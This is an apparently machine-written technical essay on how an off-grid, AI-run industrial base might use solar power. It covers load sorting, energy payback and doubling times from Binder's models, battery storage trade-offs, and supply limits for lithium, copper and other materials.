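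Sorting the loads saves a third of the cost of the power system, but the daylight-only plants lose about two-thirds of their output. The base can recover that output by building roughly 700 MW more of these machines, which would use most of the remaining surplus. The extra machines would cost $350 million if all were cheap electrolysers and $1.75 billion if all were arc furnaces. Converting the smelter would cost just under $200 million.

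The smaller solar field also leaves less margin in bad weather. When thick cloud cuts output to a fifth, it supplies about 2.2 GWh a day less than the larger field, so the base would need around 90 MW more backup engine capacity. After all these costs are included, the sorted design is between a tenth and a quarter cheaper than the fully firm one, for nearly the same output.

A real base that mainly smelts, crushes and makes hydrogen could save more than this example, while one that mainly runs data centres would save almost nothing, because nearly all its load is in the always-on group.

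### Worn equipment, buffer stocks and the value of time

Repeated starts and stops crack furnace linings and make electrolysers degrade faster. Lyu and colleagues warn that frequent short-term swings cause thermal fatigue in smelters and can shut down pots. The extra wear is tolerable for cheap equipment. If daily cycling shortened an electrolyser's life from 20 years to 15, its fixed cost would rise by about 16%, from $50 to $58 per kW a year, still far below the dividing line. The same percentage increase would matter more for an arc furnace, which is already close to the line.

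Factories also depend on one another. Sandbag's *Metallurgical Flexibility Summary* notes that it is difficult to interrupt one process in an integrated plant without risking a stoppage elsewhere. A rolling mill that works at night needs steel that the arc furnace made by day. A 100 MW furnace makes about 3,500 tonnes in fourteen hours, which is easy to stack in a yard, but the slabs go cold. Reheating them to 1,200 °C takes over 200 kWh per tonne, about half of what the furnace used to melt the steel. Stored heat could supply that energy cheaply. Hydrogen is harder to provide overnight, because a plant that uses it around the clock needs tanks or a cavern to store it.

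A more fundamental objection is that idle machines are too expensive for a fast-growing industry. At the 100% interest rate that suits a base doubling every year, an electrolyser's fixed cost would be ten times as high as at 5%.

But the fixed costs of the panels and batteries that would keep it running rise just as fast. At very high interest rates, only the purchase prices matter. Firm power for 1 kW of load takes about $9,250 of panels and batteries in Las Vegas, while daylight operation takes $978 of panels. For a plant that costs *K* per kW, the equipment needed for each kW of average output is the same when:

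(K + 978) ÷ 0.257 = (K + 9,250) ÷ 0.95

*K* comes to about $2,100, almost the same as the $2,150 at 5% interest. Fast growth makes every option more expensive but doesn't much change which factories should stop.

Shortages could change which factories should stop. Prices are a poor guide if the base can make one kind of machine much faster than another. If it has plenty of batteries but is short of electrolysers, it should run the electrolysers it has all night. If batteries are scarce, even the smelter should cut its power as far as its pots allow, and the fabs and data centres should get the remaining stored energy.

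## How storage affects the speed at which an industry can multiply its own power supply

Premise 4 is that storage and extra generation would take enough energy, material or time to slow the base's growth substantially. Prices are a poor test of this. In the Las Vegas example, firming multiplies the cost of electricity by 2.6, but that cost includes wages, profits and interest, which matter little for an industry that supplies itself. The energy requirement is harder to avoid, because smelting the metal and baking the battery materials for a new power system takes electricity, which an off-grid base can get only from the panels it already has.

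### Energy payback time and the growth bound

Embodied energy is the energy used to make a thing from raw materials. Dividing a power system's embodied energy by its output gives its energy payback time, which is how long the system must run to deliver the energy that was needed to build it:

T = embodied energy ÷ average power delivered

A system that takes 8,760 kWh to build for each kilowatt it delivers has a payback time of one year.

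Payback time limits growth. Suppose the base puts all its electricity into building more of the same power system. Each day it makes enough new equipment to raise its supply by a fraction 1/T, with T in days. Its growth rate *g* therefore cannot exceed a growth bound:

g ≤ 1 ÷ T

New panels help build the next ones as soon as they are running, so growth compounds and the supply doubles in 0.69 × T, where T is the payback time. With a payback time of one year, the supply can double in a little over eight months.

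This growth rate is a maximum because it assumes all the electricity goes to expanding the power supply. If half goes to data centres and robot factories instead, the maximum halves.

### The argument that solar panels take too long to pay back

Forethought estimates that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, based on two calculations. The first divides the physical capital of US manufacturing by the value the sector adds each year, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less. The second calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one.

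Neither calculation treats the power supply separately. The manufacturing figures cover only the factories' own buildings and machines, not the power stations that supply them or any batteries.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

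One reader of Forethought's note objected that solar panels make such speeds impossible. The reader cited a review which found that panels take one to four years, depending on the type, to generate the energy used to make them, and called this a hard limit on how fast any solar-powered factory could copy itself. Storage to keep smelters and fabs idling through cloudy weather would lengthen that time, and the reader estimated that copying the whole factory would take years.

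The objection is slightly too strict, because a payback time of one to four years allows doubling in 8 to 33 months, and it applies only to existing panels. A second reader replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year, citing duckweed, a floating plant that grows using sunlight and doubles within days. The first reader agreed that payback time could fall a lot, but expected fragility to limit the reduction, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless on Earth.

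### A night's storage with today's equipment

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) quantifies this dispute, assuming that an economy run by robots reinvests everything it makes. In June 2026, Binder used the US tables of what industries buy from one another to calculate a payback time for each industry, including everything its suppliers need.

Electricity is by far the slowest industry to pay back in a solar-powered economy, at 1.57 years. Machine tools take about a month and steel under three weeks. The whole economy could grow by at most 0.48 a year, which means doubling in about 17 months. With the present mix of fuels, the limit is 1.15 a year, or about seven months. (Making energy completely free would raise that only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then hold growth back.)

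The 0.48 figure appears to leave out storage. Binder describes the power sector in that case as utility-scale solar panels and mentions no batteries. Yet the calculation assumes that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, which would require stored solar power at night.

By a rough calculation, making the missing battery and the extra panels it requires would take about four to eight months of the base's electricity. Published life-cycle studies of lithium batteries vary widely around 300 kWh of energy to make each kWh of capacity. That figure includes heat lost in power stations that burn fuel, so an all-electric base might need as little as 120 kWh. The night battery for the 1 GW base holds 16.4 kWh per kilowatt of load, so making it would take 2,000 to 4,900 kWh per kilowatt, or what that load uses in roughly three to seven months. Replacing the electricity that the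 battery wastes takes 7% more panels, which adds about another month.

Adding this to the economy-wide figure lowers the growth bound from 0.48 to between 0.36 and 0.41 a year, which raises the doubling time from 17 months to between 20 and 23 months.

Firm power requires more equipment, which slows growth substantially. If every factory in the economy used the Las Vegas design, with 62% more panels and 23 kWh of batteries per firm kilowatt, the same method would give a doubling time of 29 to 33 months. The extra panels would account for more of the delay than the batteries. Letting cheap factories stop at night would avoid part of the delay.

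The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* directly compares power sources, using cost projections from the US renewable energy laboratory. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times.

| Power source for the whole economy | 2023 technology | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels alone | 14 months | 12 | 11 |
| Solar panels with four-hour batteries | 22 months | 18 | 17 |
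| Wind alone | 15 months | 13 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 17 | 16 |

These figures also show that batteries slow growth, though they can't be combined with the 0.48 because Binder later changed the model's setup. Batteries add about nine months with 2023 technology and six with the technology expected in 2035. This is a longer delay than the energy calculation gives for a whole night, probably because the model measures batteries by their US price, which has fallen a lot since 2023. Binder's later article estimates that, at today's costs, the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels is closer to two years than one.

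Going without storage would also slow growth, because machines would stand idle. In the first part of the series, running American plants around the clock instead of on their current schedules raises growth from 0.56 to 0.79 a year. A daylight-only industry would lose at least that gain. With today's equipment, a night battery is therefore probably worth building for all but the cheapest machines, even though it reduces growth by 14% to 24%.

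### A solar field designed to last one year

Today's panels take a lot of energy to build because their makers expect them to survive outdoors for 25 years or more. Much of that energy goes into glass. A fast-growing base gains little from panels that last this long, because most of its panels are new at any given time.

In a June analysis, Binder therefore asks how little energy a solar power system could take to build if every part had to last only one year. The resulting panel is a plastic film like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and one captures visible light while the other captures infrared.

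A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth of the weight of a conventional panel, and takes 4.1 megajoules (MJ), or about 1.1 kWh, to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would generate the energy used to make it in a little over a day. With cables and converters included, the whole field would take 1.7 days. The 1 GW base would need about 25 square kilometres of film, or a third more with storage.

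Storage is harder to make with little energy. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of material can hold, and producing materials takes a lot of energy because similar bonds must be broken. Binder concludes that a battery will usually take much more energy to build than it can store, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to produce.

The design uses iron-air cells because iron ore is almost free. Making the cells takes 3.8 MJ for each MJ they can deliver. The first charge, which turns the ore into metallic iron, takes the largest share at 1.4 MJ, partly because the cell can never return all of that energy. Nickel parts take 0.8 MJ and cooling equipment about 0.4 MJ. Today's lithium batteries take about 300 MJ per MJ of capacity, based on the life-cycle figures above.

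The design stores about 12 hours of supply. With this storage, the system on site needs 4.3 days instead of 1.7 to generate the energy used to build it. The storage cells account for 1.9 of the 2.6 extra days. Most of the rest comes from the extra panels needed because the cells return only 55% of the electricity put into them.

### Why storage hardly slows growth on site

The effect of storage on growth depends both on payback time and on the base's need to build the factories that make the panels, cables and cells. If payback time were the only factor, storage would make growth two and a half times slower.

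Binder starts with how long a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium pot designed to last a year takes 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules) to build. The metal it produces in that year carries 62 terajoules of embodied energy, so the pot breaks even after about 16 days. In an ordinary economy, the construction energy is spread over decades of output and hardly matters. But in an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so faster growth means younger factories, with their construction energy spread over less output.

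Multiplying each manufacturing step's share of the payback time by its factory's break-even time, and adding up all the steps, gives a second quantity, *S*. The bound becomes:

T × g + S × g² = 1

With *g* measured per day, the first term is the share of the base's electricity that goes directly into new power equipment. The second is the share that goes into factories. For the on-site design with storage, T is 4.3 days and S is 66 days squared. A growth rate of 0.0948 a day satisfies the equation:

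4.3 × 0.0948 + 66 × 0.0948² = 0.41 + 0.59 = 1

Dividing 0.69 by that rate gives a doubling time of 7.3 days, which matches Binder's figure.

| Design | T, days | S, days squared | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 19 days | 23 days |
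| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 13 days | 16 days |

Storage lengthens the payback time of the power equipment, but this slows growth less than it might seem to, because without storage more than four-fifths of the base's energy goes into factories. Storage also reduces S, even though the base needs extra factories to make the cells, because factories that can run at night don't have to be as large to make the same amount in a day. The two effects nearly cancel, and with delays included, storage lengthens the doubling time by less than a day.

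The last column also accounts for the time it takes to process materials and build factories. Energy used weeks before a panel starts working could instead have gone into equipment that was already multiplying. Energy used *L* days before the panel starts working therefore counts as *e* to the power *gL* times as much, where *g* is the daily growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.07 a day, energy used ten days early counts about twice.

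The penalty for storage is small only when the base is growing as fast as it can. If the base instead uses a fifth of its electricity to expand its power supply and the rest for computing and other machines, the 1 in the equation becomes 0.2, and the doubling time is 17 days without storage and 22 with it, before delays. When growth is slower, the factories are older and better used, and the payback time of the power equipment matters more. Storage then slows growth noticeably, though the doubling time is still only about three weeks.

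### Why storage speeds up growth when power travels far

Storage makes the 1,000 km system grow faster, with a doubling time of 16 days instead of 23. The reason is the power line.

A power line from a solar field without storage carries a large current at noon and nothing at night. The power it loses as heat is proportional to the square of the current, so it loses more energy in a short burst than in a steady flow that delivers the same total. If the current rises and falls like half of a sine wave over a twelve-hour day, the average of its square over 24 hours is π²/4, or about 2.5, times that of a steady current with the same daily total. The line therefore needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium to keep its losses the same as with a steady current.

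Batteries beside the panels can send the power out evenly day and night. In the 1,000 km design, this cuts the embodied energy of the cables, towers and converters from 0.95 to 0.57 MJ per watt delivered. The saving of 0.38 MJ is larger than the 0.21 MJ that the cells and extra panels add. Making the conductors takes fewer smelters, and the smelters can run at night, so S falls by almost two-thirds.

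Judged by payback time alone, storage starts to save energy at a transmission distance somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km. An off-grid base with panels around its factories sends power over much shorter distances, so the on-site rows fit it better. The 1,000 km rows would matter once an industry spread across a continent, or if it brought desert power to mines and ports elsewhere.

### Cloudy days and heavier batteries

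Twelve hours of storage would cover a typical night but not several days of cloud. Binder's figures can be used to test larger and less efficient designs. Every row after the first in the next table is a hand calculation, not a result Binder published. These calculations keep S at 66, but making more cells would take more factories, so the real doubling times would be somewhat longer.

| On-site design | T, days | Shortest doubling time, without delays |
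|---|---|---|
| Binder's, with 12 hours of iron-air storage | 4.3 | 7.3 days |
| Twice as many panels, cables and converters | 6.6 | 8.4 days |
| 72 hours of iron-air storage | 14 | 12 days |
| 12 hours of storage with ten times the embodied energy | 22 | 17 days |
| 12 hours of today's lithium batteries | 63 to 154 | 44 to 107 days |

Six times as much storage more than triples the payback time but less than doubles the time the power supply takes to double. Enlarging the factories that make catalysts, nickel and cells in proportion to the storage would raise S to about 170 and the doubling time to about 15 days. Doubling the solar field takes much less energy than adding 60 hours of storage, so overbuilding the field once again looks like the better first step. It would not keep everything running under thick cloud, but operators could cut the factories to holding power to make the 12 hours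 of storage last longer.

The fourth row follows a remark by Binder that lithium and other sealed batteries contain about ten times as much material per MJ stored. The gap in energy is larger. On life-cycle figures for today's battery industry, lithium cells take 30 to 80 times as much energy to make as the iron-air design, and they would account for most of the energy needed to build the power system. Even with the solar film that takes the least possible energy to make, the power supply would then take one and a half to three and a half months to double. The type of battery affects the doubling time far more than the number of hours it covers.

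Storing summer energy for winter makes little sense for an industry that grows this fast. If the base doubles once a year, it is about 40% larger in January than in July, so a full summer store covers a smaller share of its needs. If it doubles every ten days, it doubles 18 times in half a year, and the summer store would be negligible beside winter demand. Panels built in autumn would supply the winter instead. Where December sunlight is half the yearly average, panels running at that month's output would take twice as long to generate the energy used to make them, so growth would slow, then recover in spring.

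Growth at that speed couldn't last long in any case. Starting at 1 GW, fourteen doublings would bring the base to about 16,000 GW, close to the power all of human civilisation uses today. That would take less than five months, if scarce elements didn't run out first.

### Parts of the design that nobody has proven

Nobody has built this power system, and Binder designed it with the help of an AI model. The perovskite film is the least familiar part. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder assumes 25% for a complete panel that spends a year outdoors under thin plastic. If the actual efficiency were half that, the base would need twice as many panels. Judging by the table above, this would add only about a day to the doubling time.

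Short-lived panels and cells would be tolerable even if something else limited the base to one doubling a year, because replacing all of them annually would take about 4.3 days' output, or 1.2% of the year's electricity. Storms are a bigger worry, because a gale that destroyed the whole field at once would leave the base without the power to make a new one. Experiments have not yet settled one reader's concern that light panels would be too fragile.

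Binder's storage cells have to deliver their energy overnight and recharge the next day, while commercial iron-air batteries discharge over about 100 hours. If the base had to install 100 hours of storage to get enough power, T would rise to about 18 days and the doubling time, before delays, to about 15 days. The catalyst that helps the cells take in oxygen would have to last a year, but it has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Simpler catalysts would lower the round-trip efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

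Construction times may be the most optimistic assumption. Binder expects robots to build most of the factories in two to three weeks, and the hottest ones, such as smelters, in up to five. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. Most factories take one to two years. Even restarting the existing pots at Alba took 44 days in 2024.

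If every factory took 168 days to build, with its energy spent evenly over that time, the equation would give a doubling time of about 26 days. The figure is almost the same with or without storage, because the construction delay would outweigh everything else. It again assumes very light factories. Binder also ran the 1,000 km design with storage using the amounts of equipment that today's industries need, and the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days before counting delays.

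All these results assume an industry that already has the right mix of machines for growing fast. Binder, posting as djbinder, told a reader that growth with today's equipment is much slower. In Binder's model of the transition, US electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

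An off-grid base would start just as slowly. Its first panels and batteries would come from today's suppliers, with today's embodied energy, and its first doublings would take a year or more. Storage would slow growth most during these early doublings, before the base could make anything like Binder's film and iron cells.

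## Whether lithium, copper and other materials would run short

Even a base with surplus electricity needs particular elements to build its batteries. If it couldn't obtain them fast enough, a lack of storage would slow its growth, and energy payback times don't account for this limit.

A material can run short in three ways. Its resources (all the deposits that someone might eventually mine) can run out. Its reserves (the resources that companies could mine at a profit today) can also run out, though they grow when prices rise or explorers find new deposits. Mines and refineries may also fail to deliver enough in a given year, long before either runs out.

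### What a terawatt of firm power would need

If off-grid bases grew to a total of 1 TW, a little under a third of the world's average electricity use, they would need 17 TWh of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. This assumes 17 kWh of batteries per kW, roughly enough for a night. World demand for batteries of every kind was just over 1.5 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, so the bases would need about eleven years' worth at that rate.

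*Opportunities and challenges for the expansion of LFP battery supply chains* (Wikoff, Stetson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ingredients for 2.3 TWh of LFP batteries. Its totals work out at 0.48 kg of lithium carbonate, 0.73 kg of iron and 1.3 kg of phosphoric acid per kWh. These are minimums because they assume that factories waste nothing. A more realistic figure for lithium carbonate is about 0.6 kg per kWh, which contains 0.11 kg of lithium.

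The other two main materials are graphite and copper. In the 500-gram, 66-watt-hour cell described in *Research on Spent LiFePO4 Electric Vehicle Battery Disposal*, graphite makes up 17% of the weight and copper foil 10.5%, or 1.3 kg and 0.8 kg per kWh. *Hydrometallurgical Strategy To Reduce Waste through the Recycling of Lithium Iron Phosphate* gives a similar share for copper but only 13% for the graphite side. Newer cells store more energy per kilogram, so these per-kWh figures are probably too high for them.

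| Material | Needed per kWh | Needed for 17 TWh | World mine output in 2025 | Years of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 0.11 kg | 1.9 million tonnes | 0.29 million tonnes | 6.4 |
| Graphite | 1.3 kg | 22 million tonnes | 1.8 million tonnes (natural only) | 12 |
| Phosphate rock | 4 to 24 kg | 70 to 400 million tonnes | 250 million tonnes | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Copper | 0.8 kg | 14 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 0.6 |

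The output figures come from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which publishes a short data sheet on each mineral every year. Graphite looks worst, but Stewart (2026), in *Graphite (Natural)*, notes that synthetic graphite competes with mined graphite in batteries. Factories make synthetic graphite by heating petroleum coke or a similar carbon source to nearly 3,000 °C, so a base with enough carbon and electricity doesn't need a graphite mine.

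There is no such option for lithium. Jaskula (2026) estimates in *Lithium* that batteries already use 88% of the world's supply, so the new bases couldn't get much by outbidding makers of glass and grease.

The copper supply looks ample, but batteries are only part of the demand. A solar farm uses very roughly 3 kg of copper per kW of panels, mostly in cables and transformers. At 6 kW of panels per kW of firm power, the solar farms would need about 18 million tonnes of copper, more than the batteries would.

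### How many doublings the ground allows

Reserves are far larger than annual output. The next table shows how much firm power each material's reserves could support if every tonne went into batteries, and how many times an industry already at 1 TW could double before reaching that limit.

| Material | Reserves | Firm power they support | Doublings after 1 TW | Doublings if all known resources count |
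|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 37 million tonnes | 20 TW | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Natural graphite | 310 million tonnes | 14 TW | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Copper | 980 million tonnes | 70 TW | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Phosphate rock | 73 billion tonnes | 180 to 1,000 TW | 7.5 to 10 | 9.5 to 12 |

Lithium reserves would therefore last until the industry used about as much power as all of humanity does now. A 1 GW base would reach 1 TW after ten doublings and could double four more times before reserves ran out. Counting all known lithium resources, rather than only reserves, roughly quadruples the supply but adds only two doublings. Even a large error in the supply estimate would make little difference to how long exponential growth could last.

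Annual output would become a limit much sooner. One 1 GW base needs about 1,900 tonnes of lithium for its night battery, or 0.6% of what the world mined in 2025. All of that year's output would make night batteries for 155 GW of bases. A 1 GW base that doubled every year would need more lithium than that in its ninth year, even if nobody else bought batteries.

A purpose-built solar industry growing at the speeds Binder calculates would reach this limit quickly. The world's mines produce enough lithium in ten days for about 4 GW of firm power. A 1 GW base that doubled every ten days would outgrow this supply after three doublings, or 30 days, unless its own lithium mines doubled just as fast.

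Existing mining industries have never expanded at anything like that rate. World lithium output outside the United States was 6,100 tonnes in 1994, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). It has since doubled every 5.6 years on average. Growth has been faster recently. Jaskula's figure for 2025 is 31% above the one for 2024, a rate that would double output in about two and a half years. Even if output kept growing that fast, a base doubling every year would need all of it by about the fourteenth year.

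Metals Wire's *Global Cobalt and Lithium Production Capacity Set to Double by 2030* reports a slower USGS forecast, in which cobalt and lithium capacity doubles in five years. The IEA says new mines need many years to get permits and start production. Large copper mines have often taken more than fifteen years to go from discovery to first metal. Construction is the shorter part, taking perhaps two to four years for a mine and one to three for a refinery.

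### Ordinary materials in the wrong form

Iron and phosphorus are so common that they rarely come up in discussions of battery supply. LFP batteries would need only a tiny fraction of the iron that steelmakers use, and Jasinski (2026), in *Phosphate Rock*, expects no imminent shortage of phosphate. But battery factories need both in very pure form, and Wikoff and colleagues think this purity requirement could limit production.

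Battery makers get most of their iron as iron sulphate, a cheap by-product of making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint. Pigment plants produce at most about 6 million tonnes of it a year, and many are moving to a process that produces none. The 17 TWh of batteries would need 34 million tonnes of iron sulphate. Manufacturers could start from iron metal or iron oxide instead, but these dissolve slowly and need more acid or more mixing.

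Phosphoric acid has a similar problem, because most of it goes into fertiliser and isn't pure enough for batteries. Wikoff and colleagues estimate that 2.3 TWh of LFP batteries would use between 15% and 77% of the purer acid the world makes in a year. At that rate, 17 TWh would use between one and six years of that production. The low figures apply if producers use electric furnaces, and the high figures if they treat poor ore with sulphuric acid and purify the result.

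The sulphuric acid could be hard to supply at a base that runs on sunlight, because up to 80% of the world's supply starts as sulphur that refineries remove from oil and gas. The acid route would need about 44 million tonnes for the 17 TWh. In 2026, sulphur ran short after the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping during the conflict in the Middle East, and in May China curbed its exports of sulphuric acid. The IEA reports that acid then became the largest cost at some mineral processing plants, ahead of energy.

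An electric furnace avoids the need for sulphuric acid. It heats phosphate rock with silica and coke until phosphorus boils off, and the plant then burns the phosphorus and dissolves the product in water. This takes roughly 13 MWh per tonne of phosphorus, or about 5 kWh of electricity per kWh of battery capacity. Making each kWh of capacity already takes 120 kWh or more, so the base could easily supply the extra electricity.

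The iron problem is partly commercial too. Wikoff and colleagues worry that iron producers won't bother to make a small, specialised product when the by-product sells for about $100 a tonne. A base that makes its own steel could set aside a little iron for batteries even at a loss. It would still have to find out which impurities matter, because battery makers keep most of this secret and there is no public standard for "battery-grade" iron or acid.

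### What happened to lithium prices in 2026

Battery-grade lithium carbonate averaged $63,700 a tonne in 2022, and high prices led companies to build mines. By 2025 the average had fallen to $9,000. In the first half of that year, buyers and sellers expected a surplus, and some producers cut output or postponed expansions. The IEA reports that lithium companies reduced investment by around 40%.

IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports 108 GW of new battery storage in 2025, 40% more than the year before. Lithium prices began to climb in the second half of 2025, and by April 2026 they were more than double their January 2025 level.

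Lithium carbonate prices fell back during the summer. The research firm InfoLink expected them to average 140,000 yuan (about $20,000) a tonne in August, down from roughly 156,000 in July, according to Das (2026), *Lithium carbonate prices fall 10.3%, energy storage cells extend decline*. InfoLink forecast a slight recovery in the autumn, then a small surplus in 2027, with prices of 110,000 to 130,000 yuan in the first half of that year.

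Supply responded to prices, but slowly. Jaskula attributes the 31% jump in output in 2025 partly to the high prices of 2021 to early 2023, which suggests a delay of two to three years. Once a mine opens, its output can rise quickly. After two mines opened in Mali, the country's output rose in a year from 770 tonnes to 9,400, enough for the night batteries of five 1 GW bases. China raised its output by half.

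The price rise did little to stop people from building batteries. An increase from $10,000 to $20,000 a tonne adds about $6 per kWh, or around 5% of the price of a complete system. The IEA estimates an even smaller effect, with a tripling of all battery mineral prices making storage systems and electric cars about 5% more expensive.

A self-building base could still run short. During the 2026 squeeze, demand for lithium was growing by about 20% to 25% a year, and buyers could draw on stocks and on mines in a dozen countries. A base that doubles every year grows four or five times as fast. If a mine takes three years to open, the base must start work on it when it is an eighth of the size it will be at opening. It therefore has to plan each mine for a much larger industry than the one that starts building it.

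Longer-term forecasts are less reassuring than InfoLink's. The IEA expects a lithium shortfall to last until 2035 and copper supply to fall about 25% short in that year. These projections count only existing and announced mines, so the gaps tend to shrink as new projects appear. Last year's edition of the IEA forecast put the copper gap at 30%.

### A base that cannot import cells

The mines are spread over many countries, but the factories that turn their output into batteries are mostly in China. IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) estimates that China made well over 80% of all batteries in 2025 and has almost all the world's capacity to make LFP cells. Nearly every battery on a public grid depends on China for at least one step. China also refined 57% of the world's lithium in 2024, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable development think tank, and it mines 82%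 of the natural graphite.

In October 2025, China announced export controls on the most vulnerable parts of the lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery supply chain, including cathode materials, graphite anodes, and the equipment and know-how for making batteries. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* estimates that a one-month halt in Chinese battery exports would cost electric car factories elsewhere $17 billion in output.

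A young base could get around this by stockpiling. The lithium carbonate for a 1 GW base's night battery weighs about 10,000 tonnes, which fits in one small cargo ship. An off-grid base can still trade, and a few shiploads would cover its first three or four doublings. The base could also buy finished cells in advance, though they would weigh more, at around 100,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

After that, it would have to copy the whole chain, and any missing step would stop production. The IEA reports that companies trying this outside China can buy some of the machines from only a handful of firms, spend a long time adjusting new plants before the product is pure enough, and pay 20% to over 150% more to build refineries. In Chinese battery factories, well over 90% of the cells made are good enough to sell, while new factories often waste a much larger share.

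Many of these obstacles come from a lack of experience, which capable AI ought to be good at overcoming. An automated base could run hundreds of test lines at once and share every result. But the chemistry limits how fast each test can run, and checking that a cell lasts thousands of cycles takes months even when engineers speed up the ageing.

### Batteries without lithium or copper

Sodium-ion batteries would remove several limits together because they need no lithium or copper foil and use a different form of carbon in place of graphite. Aluminium foil can replace the copper because sodium, unlike lithium, doesn't react with aluminium at the negative electrode. The IEA points out that nearly all existing and planned sodium-ion factories are also in China, so a base that couldn't import cells would still have to learn to make them.

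Iron-air batteries would strain material supplies far less than lithium batteries. Binder's design for an overnight iron-air battery uses about 1.7 kg of iron ore per kWh, so 17 TWh would take 29 million tonnes, about 1% of the roughly 2,500 million tonnes mined each year. The design also uses about 22 grams of nickel per kWh, or 370,000 tonnes in total, which is roughly a tenth of the world's annual production. Storing the same 17 TWh in lithium batteries would take more than six years of the world's lithium production. However, today's commercial iron-air batteries discharge too slowly to empty in one night.

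Aluminium can replace copper in most of the other wiring. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, lists power cable and electrical equipment among the uses where it already does. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, so the metal for either cable takes nearly the same energy to make. A base that can smelt aluminium therefore loses little by saving its copper for motors and transformers, where space is limited.

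### Which elements run out first

Binder calculated how much of each element a much larger industry would need if it used the short-lived solar film and iron-air cells. The calculations cover power levels from 18 TW, about what humanity uses now, to 6,000 TW, which would require covering all the land on Earth with panels. The last column was calculated by hand from those figures.

| Element | Main use in the design | Needed at 18 TW, million tonnes | Needed at 6,000 TW, million tonnes | Reserves, million tonnes | Power at which reserves run out |
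|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Panels | 0.06 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | Panels | 1.6 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | Panels | 0.22 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | Storage | 4.7 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 15.9 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | Panels | 1.1 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | Storage and transmission towers | 495 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
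| Zinc | Panels | 0.38 | 125 | 240 | Not reached |

The first three elements to run short are caesium, iodine and tin, all of which are used in the solar panels. Binder expects demand for caesium and iodine, which are ingredients of the perovskite layers, to exceed reserves at around 100 TW, and demand for tin to do so closer to 1,000 TW. Leaving out the batteries would save none of these elements, and building extra panels to avoid storage would use them up sooner.

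Of the materials needed for storage, nickel would run out first, at about the same industrial scale as tin, although Binder doesn't mention nickel as a constraint. By then the industry would be thirty times the size of today's civilisation, and known nickel resources are at least two and a half times the reserves.

The early shortages of iodine and caesium have remedies. Seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. The base could also return to silicon panels, which contain neither element but take far more energy to make. Copper would last longer than the table suggests. Flanagan cites an estimate that 3.5 billion tonnes of copper are still undiscovered, which together with known resources would be enough for about 5,700 TW.

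### What robots could speed up

Machines that work day and night could shorten exploration drilling, digging and construction, but not the wait for permits, which depends on governments and nearby residents.

No one can control the quality of the ore. Copper miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and lower grades cut output at several American mines in 2025. If the grade halved, robots would have to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. The extra energy would be small, perhaps 3 kWh for the copper in each kWh of battery capacity, but the base would need twice as many excavators, mills and waste heaps.

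Refining chemistry sets a minimum time for each batch. Copper refineries use an electric current to plate pure metal onto sheets. This takes about a week, because a stronger current would work faster but make the metal grow in spikes. Building more tanks would increase the base's copper output without shortening the wait for the first sheet.

Evaporation ponds supply much of South America's lithium, but the sun takes a year or more to concentrate the brine. If it took eighteen months, a base that doubles every year would be nearly three times as large when the lithium came out as when the brine went in. Hard-rock ore suits such a base better because it can be processed within days, and even a week's delay hardly matters at that rate of growth. A kiln can roast the ore in hours at about 1,050 °C, and a refinery can then turn the result into lithium carbonate within days.
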